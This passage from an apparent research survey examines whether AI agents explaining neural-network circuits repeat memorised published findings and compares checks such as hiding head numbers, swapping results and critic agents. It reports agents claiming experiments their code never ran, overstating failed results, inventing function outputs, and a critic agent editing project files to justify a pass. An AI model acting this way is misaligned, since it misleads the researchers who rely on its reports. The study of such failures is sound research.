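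Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. That is plausible, but the agent didn't need to remember it, because the hypothesis was in its instructions. General optimism could also explain the result, since agents report failed experiments too favourably even when no famous paper is involved. Running the same task with a false hypothesis, or with one from an unpublished study, would help separate these explanations.

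The agent's conclusion was probably true as well. Other researchers' work supports the circuit, so the negative score more likely reflects a fault in the agent's experiment than in the original finding. The agent ignored its data, which is one of the two conditions for inheriting a bias, but the account it followed wasn't obviously skewed or wrong.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan (2025) describes a related failure on the same type of task. An agent claimed to have validated its circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on a list and never tested the subject model. A circuit copied from memory would pass that check as easily as one found by experiment. Tan also reports that agents sometimes claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code contained no such experiment.

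### Circuits with no published answer

One way to avoid recall is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers from an existing benchmark. They left out the benchmark's two indirect-object tasks because an agent might have memorised the answers.

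Each transformer carries out a short program, such as calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Earlier researchers compiled the programs into transformers, then retrained the transformers so that the weights looked more natural but each component kept its role. The correct role of each of the 163 components therefore comes from the program rather than from a researcher's interpretation. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so a model could have seen some of the programs, but it is unlikely to have read much about how any of these networks works.

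Khan and colleagues' agent observes a component, proposes a role, and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the role, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end, it gives each component one of five general tags and describes the whole circuit's task. Two language models judged the task descriptions, and a description counted as correct only if both accepted it.

| Explainer model | Tags correct | Tasks correct | Tasks correct without the observation stage | Tasks correct without the testing stage |
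| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Agents can therefore explain circuits even when there is no published answer to remember. The tag scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that gave every component the most common tag would be right 44% of the time. The detailed descriptions of components were also weaker, with the best model averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

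The last two columns show how well agents do with only part of the evidence. Without the testing stage, GPT-5.4's score for identifying tasks fell by only three percentage points. The agent always had examples of the network's inputs and outputs, which often make the task easy to guess. Claude's guess about entity tracking raised the same problem, but here recall of published findings is largely ruled out.

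On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified the task as often as Khan and colleagues' agent did (77%) when both used the same Claude model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in the remaining four it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent examined the mechanism.

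When the agents did look at the data, their hypotheses usually followed from what they saw. Khan and colleagues checked this by hand for 17 components and found that, for the three stronger models, the preceding observations fully supported nearly every hypothesis. Most failures came later, from tests that didn't really test the hypothesis or from code that didn't run. For unfamiliar circuits, those problems seem to matter more than bias toward ideas from the literature.

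Planted circuits are tidier than natural ones, so Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Its discoverers published it after the reported end of the explainers' training data. Three people rated the explanations of its ten components:

| Explainer model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
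| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is good evidence that an explainer can work out what components do in a natural circuit it hasn't memorised, though the test covered only ten components and the models may have known earlier research on how language models do arithmetic. Gemini did well on the planted circuits but badly here because it often treated a component as important when its output merely correlated with the answer. This is an error in interpreting evidence, and it can be explained without any bias from the literature.

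### Rediscovery without web access

Other researchers test agents by asking them to rediscover published findings. They usually hide the original paper and turn off web access, which stops an agent from looking up the answer but not from remembering it.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of agents the questions behind three conference papers about the workings of neural networks. One paper asked whether a game-playing network makes internal plans. On average, the agents recovered 62.7% of the papers' main findings. They recovered 75.8% for the paper from 2025, and 70.4% and 41.9% for the two from 2026. This order would be expected if the agents were recalling results, since the models had more opportunity to learn those of the older paper, but three papers are too few to separate the effect of age from that of difficulty.

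Du and Chung's comparison with other systems counts against a simple recall explanation. Those systems used some of the same language models but recovered only 6–19% of the findings from the 2025 paper. Models that remembered the findings well should have reported more of them in any system. On two other questions, some of the agents' discoveries also closely matched papers that appeared after the models' training data ended.

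Features may be harder to recall than attention heads. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked agents to find the best feature for a concept, such as text in Portuguese, among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder. The reference features came from Neuronpedia, so some of the answers were probably public. But an agent could only use them by remembering an arbitrary number, and the agents' mistakes don't suggest that they were recalling answers. Claude Sonnet 5 often saw the reference feature in its search results and chose a different one. Claude Opus 5 once chose a feature for Portuguese that responded more strongly to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81).

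In a broader benchmark, *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover findings from machine-learning papers, most of them about language models' behaviour rather than their internals. To check for recall, they compared scores across difficulty levels and the models' training cutoff dates, and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination. This comparison could easily miss recall of a few famous results, because it tests for a pattern across many papers.

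Agents' transcripts can reveal recall that average scores would hide. *ReproBAIT* (2026) describes agents that tried to rebuild AI tools for biology. A language model searched 72 transcripts for details of the original tools that weren't in the material supplied to the agents. It found clear signs of recall in seven runs and suggestive signs in another 17. Of these 24 runs, 17 involved PMPNN, although agents had attempted each of the three tools equally often.

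The search can find recall only when an agent puts it into words, and reading explanations for borrowed terms has the same weakness. The search would have flagged little of Claude's work on the indirect-object circuit.

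## Checks that tell recall from evidence

When an explanation matches both the published account and the data, it could have come from either. Zhang and Li prove that examining a single run can't show which. For any record of an agent's work, they construct two agents that would both produce that record and the same answer from the original data, but would respond differently if the data changed. A judge that sees only one run has to give both agents the same score. To learn what an explainer relies on, researchers have to change its input and see whether the answer changes.

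### Asking without data

The easiest check is to ask for the explanation before showing the explainer any results, as Haklay and colleagues did when they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit.

A correct answer is good evidence of recall only if it would be hard to guess. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so someone picking three at random has a one in 487,344 chance of choosing exactly the three name movers. But "a late head copies the answer to the output" is a sensible guess for many circuits. Claude guessed something like this about entity tracking without recognising the task.

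Naming the circuit in the question may prompt the explainer to recall things that its ordinary instructions wouldn't. Giving it those instructions without the results would better test what it recalls while working.

If an explainer gives the same label with and without data, and direct measurements show that the label is wrong, that would be good evidence of an inherited error. The answer without data isn't enough by itself, because an explainer can know a published label and not use it, as Claude's explanations of fully shuffled results showed.

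### Hiding names and numbers

An explainer may also recognise a circuit from the names of its components. Haklay and colleagues' agent received the layer and head number of each component it studied. If a model has memorised that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover, it may need only the number and a typical sentence to recall the published role.

Researchers could hide the names of the model and task, renumber the attention heads, and leave the experimental results unchanged. If the explainer then stopped giving the published label, it had probably been getting the label from the names. In biology, hiding gene names made agents much more likely to follow altered data, but nobody seems to have tried the equivalent with attention heads. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out causes by experiment, also removes cues about the subject area, partly because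 models differ in how much they know about each field.

Renumbering the layers also removes useful information, because a head's depth limits what it can do. Heads in the first layer can use little except individual tokens and their positions, and a head can use another head's output only if the other head is in an earlier layer. In the indirect-object circuit, the previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4, and the induction heads that use their output are in layers 5 and 6. An explainer that isn't given the layer order might do worse for reasons unrelated to memory.

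A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer work side by side and the model adds their outputs together. Shuffling only these numbers is therefore the better first test. Researchers could then replace the layer numbers with letters in the same order, which hides the exact layer but still shows which heads come earlier.

The example sentences are harder to disguise than the head numbers. An explainer trained on text about the indirect-object task may recognise "John gave a drink to" even if the heads are renumbered. Changing the sentences enough to prevent this could also change what the heads do.

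### Removing and exchanging results

Researchers can also keep the names and change the data. This should be easier in interpretability than in biology, where Zhang and Li had to edit data files for each question. An interpretability agent gets its results through software, so a researcher could make the software return no results for one head, or return another head's results.

In the indirect-object circuit, heads 9.9 and 8.6 both act at the end of the sentence, but 9.9 attends to "Mary" and 8.6 attends to the second "John". If their labels were swapped, any experiment the agent requested on 9.9 would run on 8.6, and the reverse. An explainer that followed the data would then describe "9.9" as attending to the repeated name. If it still called "9.9" a name mover, it would be favouring the published role over the results.

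Both sets of results would come from real heads, so unlike the shuffled results in Haklay and colleagues' noise test, they would look realistic and support a definite alternative.

The test must let the explainer answer that the evidence is insufficient, or a forced choice will look like recall. Researchers also need to repeat runs on unaltered data to measure how often labels change by chance, since Haklay and colleagues found large differences between runs. Even then, an explainer may keep the published label because it correctly treats the results as a likely mix-up. Swapping heads from neighbouring layers makes this less likely, and the explainer's written reasoning may show whether it detected a conflict.

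An exchange tests the final label, so it can miss a bias in which hypotheses the explainer considers. In an ecology experiment, *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) altered a table of wildlife observations to contradict real patterns, such as fungi being most common in autumn, and left the accompanying photographs unchanged. The findings its system ended up supporting followed the altered table. But the system kept proposing hypotheses without looking at the data first, and the share of data-based proposals fell as the run went on. Testing removed the wrong hypotheses but couldn't supply correct ones that the system never proposed.

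### A worked example with 40 heads

Suppose an explainer labels 40 heads that a paper has already described, and 30 of its labels match the paper. Researchers then remove the results for each head, and the explainer changes or withdraws 18 of the 30 matching labels. When the researchers next swap results between heads with different roles, the explainer switches to the label that the new results support in 12 of those 18 cases.

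| Outcome | Heads |
| --- | --- |
| Matches the paper, responds to removal and follows the exchange | 12 |
| Matches the paper and responds to removal, but doesn't follow the exchange | 6 |
| Matches the paper and stays the same when the results are removed | 12 |
| Doesn't match the paper | 10 |

Agreement with the paper is 30/40, or 75%. Evidence-grounded accuracy, which Zhang and Li used in biology, counts only the first row, so it is 12/40, or 30%. With only 40 heads, the 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

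The difference between 75% and 30% comes from 18 labels that match the paper but fail at least one test. Many of those labels may be correct, so the difference is not the rate of inherited bias. To find the inherited errors, researchers would have to measure what the 18 heads do. If three of the published labels turned out to be wrong, the explainer would probably have inherited three errors, or 7.5% of its labels.

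The ten labels that don't match the paper also need checking. They get no credit under evidence-grounded accuracy, even if the explainer is right and the paper is wrong. Disagreements like these led Haklay and colleagues to find that some published labels were too broad.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can avoid relying on published labels by building a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes software that compiles human-readable code into a transformer's weights, so the code serves as an exact answer key. But compiled transformers are inefficient and unrealistic, and they can implement only a limited range of programs.

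*InterpBench* (2024) presents 86 networks that are more realistic, and Khan and colleagues used 84 of them to test their agents. The paper treats these networks as an easy case, arguing that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on leading language models. A method could still succeed on them and fail on leading models.

A planted circuit prevents an explainer from reciting a specific published answer, but it reveals an inherited bias only if the mechanism differs from what the explainer expects. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes such differences in some of its more than 2,000 test functions, which an explainer could run on chosen inputs but not look inside. Some functions follow a familiar rule with an exception, such as giving each country's capital but returning "undefined" for countries in South America. An explainer that tries only Japan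 and Germany will probably settle on "capital city" and miss the exception.

The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It did well overall on familiar relations such as countries and capitals, scoring 0.78. But when a relation had an exception, only two of the ten test examples covered it, so an explainer could miss the exception completely and still get the other eight right.

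Some of the failures came from narrow searches rather than from reliance on familiar rules. When agents had to discover which concept a function responded to, they tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. Giving the GPT-4 agent some examples at the start raised its score on these functions from 0.56 to 0.89. A narrow search can therefore be mistaken for a strong prior. Llama-2 agents often made up a function's output without running it, which replaces evidence with expectation more directly. All these models are now old, and *FIND* tests general knowledge rather than knowledge of interpretability research.

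*SciGame* (2026) tests newer models on original and altered scientific laws. When nine models received a fixed set of four observations, they succeeded in 58.6% of episodes with original laws from its "historical" collection and 21.3% with original laws from its "temporal" collection. With altered laws, they did worse on the historical collection than on the temporal one. If the historical laws are more familiar, we would expect this pattern from a prior that helps models with the original laws but misleads them on altered versions.

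But altered laws may also be harder to identify. According to *SciGame*, four observations are enough to fit many of the original laws but not to work out the altered forms. In the temporal collection, success fell from 21.3% on the original laws to 8.9% on the altered ones. Letting models choose their own experiments didn't reliably help with them. GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

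Researchers could build two small transformers that both do modular addition, one using the published Fourier method and the other using a stored table of answers. If an explainer reported the Fourier method in both, it would be repeating a well-known finding that doesn't apply to the second transformer. The researchers would first need to check that the data given to the explainer are enough to tell the two mechanisms apart. This test doesn't seem to exist yet.

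### Findings newer than the explainer

Another way to prevent recall is to use a natural circuit that researchers described after the explainer's training data ended, as Khan and colleagues did with the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. They also ran their own interventions to work out each component's role, so they did not have to rely entirely on the published description.

If explainers do much worse on new findings than on equally difficult old ones, recall has probably raised their scores on the old ones. But it is hard to match old and new findings for difficulty. Developers may also report imprecise dates for their training data, and earlier papers may already contain most of the idea behind a new finding. Each test will also become less useful as later models train on the new findings it uses.

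Success on a new circuit doesn't show what an explainer would do if it had learned a wrong answer. To test that, researchers could take a claim that the explainer learned in training and that was corrected only after its training data ended, then give it the data behind the correction. If it repeated the old claim, and would have done so whatever the data, it would meet both conditions for inheriting a bias. Nick Cammarata's new account of the neuron that responds to cars and cats would be a candidate for this test if other researchers confirm it.

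### Predicting new experiments

A good explanation should help someone predict the result of an experiment that the explainer hasn't seen. An overclaimed label will lead to wrong predictions in the cases it doesn't fit, as "previous-token head" often would for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. The predictions need a baseline that ignores the explanation, since simple rules that don't use a feature's label can score well.

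Predicting a model's outputs is a weak test of a claim about its internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as the level of oversight or the estimated risk, and each rule used one to four of them. Another language model saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and proposed a rule. The researchers then tested that rule on inputs the second model had not seen.

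The researchers trained some of the models to describe their rules truthfully, some to describe false rules, and some to give no explanation. When the descriptions were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. In the other two cases, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

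Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's decision when the predictor already has the example decisions, the model's own description and the new input. If the tool adds nothing, I is zero and no gain is possible. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence that an explanation used internal data only if the predictor couldn't have made them from the inputs, outputs and descriptions alone.

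Interventions inside the network are more informative. An explainer that calls head 9.9 a name mover should predict that removing it lowers the probability of "Mary". But a correct explanation can fail this test. When Haklay and colleagues' agent removed 9.9, the right name's probability fell by only 0.08–0.16, perhaps partly because backup heads took over. Someone who knew the head's role but not about the backups would probably have predicted a larger drop.

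A correct explanation recalled from a paper would also pass this check, so the check can reveal errors in an explanation but not its source. To find the source, researchers would have to combine this check with one of the tests that change the data.

### Comparing heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need published labels. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has two sets of weights. The query and key weights (KQ) determine where it attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swapped each set separately on 40 examples of the task and calculated:

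distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move after the swap. It is zero if they don't change.

They then used these distances to score groups of heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is:

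(b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all heads is close to 1 if the groups are compact and well separated. It is negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Average silhouette score | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
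| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The experts' groups scored better than random groups in every circuit, so the measure detects some real structure. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the published ones. The exception was Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

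However, even the experts' scores are low. The published groups may be poor, or the measure may be flawed. Each head's weights are adapted to the input it receives at its own layer, so swapping heads between layers could disrupt the model even if the two heads do the same job. For the acronym circuit, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the experts' scored 0.16, but this doesn't prove that the agent's was more accurate.

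The measure can't detect recall, because an explainer that reproduced the published groups from memory would get the same score as the experts. The score also doesn't depend on the labels, so a group of name movers would score the same under any name. The measure is more useful as a check on the literature, because if a different grouping consistently scored much higher than the published one, researchers would have a reason to re-examine the published roles.

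### Supplying null results and corrections

Researchers could also try to reduce the bias, for example by giving the explainer null results and corrections along with the data. In Gracia's study of European laws, the larger models nearly always chose the corrected text once it was dated and labeled as a correction. Nobody seems to have tested this with a correction to an interpretability finding.

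*Mechanist* (2026) describes a group of agents that search a database of published findings and methods before proposing hypotheses. If the database contains mostly successes, the search could reinforce the bias the language model learned in training. Adding failed experiments to the database and linking each claim to later corrections might reduce that bias.

Khan and colleagues' agent uses null results within a single run. When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent sees that hypothesis again before it proposes another. Khan and colleagues tried removing the whole testing stage, but they didn't separately test the effect of showing the agent refuted hypotheses. They also recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

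An explainer could repeat a correction as uncritically as it repeated the original claim. A fair test would therefore include cases where the original claim is right.

### Unlearning a single claim

Developers could instead try to remove a false claim from the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, using papers from a public training collection, including 91 that had since been retracted. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about each claim, trained models to forget the answers to one set, and tested them on both. If a model had forgotten the claim itself, it should have done worse on both sets.

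For the retracted papers, one unlearning method reduced OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set. The model had mostly learned not to answer particular questions. Another method, used on Llama-3-8B, reduced accuracy on the other set from 76% to 13%, but it also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65% to 51%.

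The study included computer-science papers but didn't test explanations of neural networks. Forgetting also seems a poor remedy for many overclaimed findings in interpretability. For example, an explainer needs to remember the claim about induction heads and learn which definition of in-context learning it fits. Developers would also need to know which claims are wrong before removing them.

### Critic agents

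Critic agents have had more testing in interpretability. Bai and colleagues built one called MechEvalAgent, which reads a project's report, runs its code, and checks whether the conclusions follow from the results. It also tries to replicate the results without seeing the report and tests whether the findings apply to new data or models.

Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. It usually took less than half an hour on an AI-generated project and about an hour on a human one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. The full system, which ran the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, but versions that read only the report or couldn't run the code agreed on about 45%.

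In one project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit a model uses for unanswerable questions. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction, while the human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient. But human reviewers caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed, such as an agent reporting a score from one part of a task as the score for the whole task.

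These results probably overstate how well MechEvalAgent has been validated. Only one person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers were authors of the paper. They rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but no independent reviewer confirmed the 51 additional failures.

A critic like this can catch an explainer that keeps a published conclusion despite its own results, as when MechEvalAgent flagged the "strongly supports" verdict on the indirect-object circuit. It is less likely to catch a familiar label that fits the available data but is wrong, especially if the critic has learned the same label. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether MechEvalAgent misses such labels. Critics can also be too optimistic. In early runs, Bai and colleagues found that MechEvalAgent sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass or played down negative evidence. Stricter instructions and limits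 on file access largely prevented the file changes.

### Using several models

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests of its hypotheses, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of attempts but scored only 1.24 for its test designs. Using GPT-5.4 to design the tests and Claude to run them might work better than using either alone, though Khan and colleagues didn't try this.

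Requiring two judges to agree makes it harder for a judge to inflate the score of an explanation it wrote. This requirement doesn't help if both judges have learned the same mistaken account.

Researchers should still test a label that several explainers agree on, because models from different companies share many preferences. Disagreement may be more useful, because it shows which heads are worth measuring directly. It is unknown whether disagreement also helps find inherited errors.

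### The checks compared

| Check | Bias it can reveal | Main blind spot | Tried in interpretability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking without data | Memorised labels | The explainer may know a label without using it | Yes |
| Hiding names and numbers | Labels recalled from a famous task or head number | Hiding layers also hides useful information about depth | No |
| Removing results | Labels kept without evidence | A forced choice can look like recall | Only with noise |
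| Exchanging two heads' results | Published labels kept against contrary data | The explainer may rightly suspect a mix-up | No |
| Planted mechanisms | Familiar mechanisms reported where they don't apply | Unfamiliar mechanisms may simply be harder to identify | Yes, but not with a misleading familiar answer |
| Findings after the training cutoff | Scores raised by recall | Older papers may contain the same idea | Yes |
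| Predicting new interventions | Overclaimed labels | A correct answer from memory also passes | Partly |
| Swap-based distance | Published groups that don't fit the model's behaviour | It ignores what the labels say | Yes |
| Critic agents | Conclusions that contradict the explainer's own results | The critic may share the explainer's bias | Yes |
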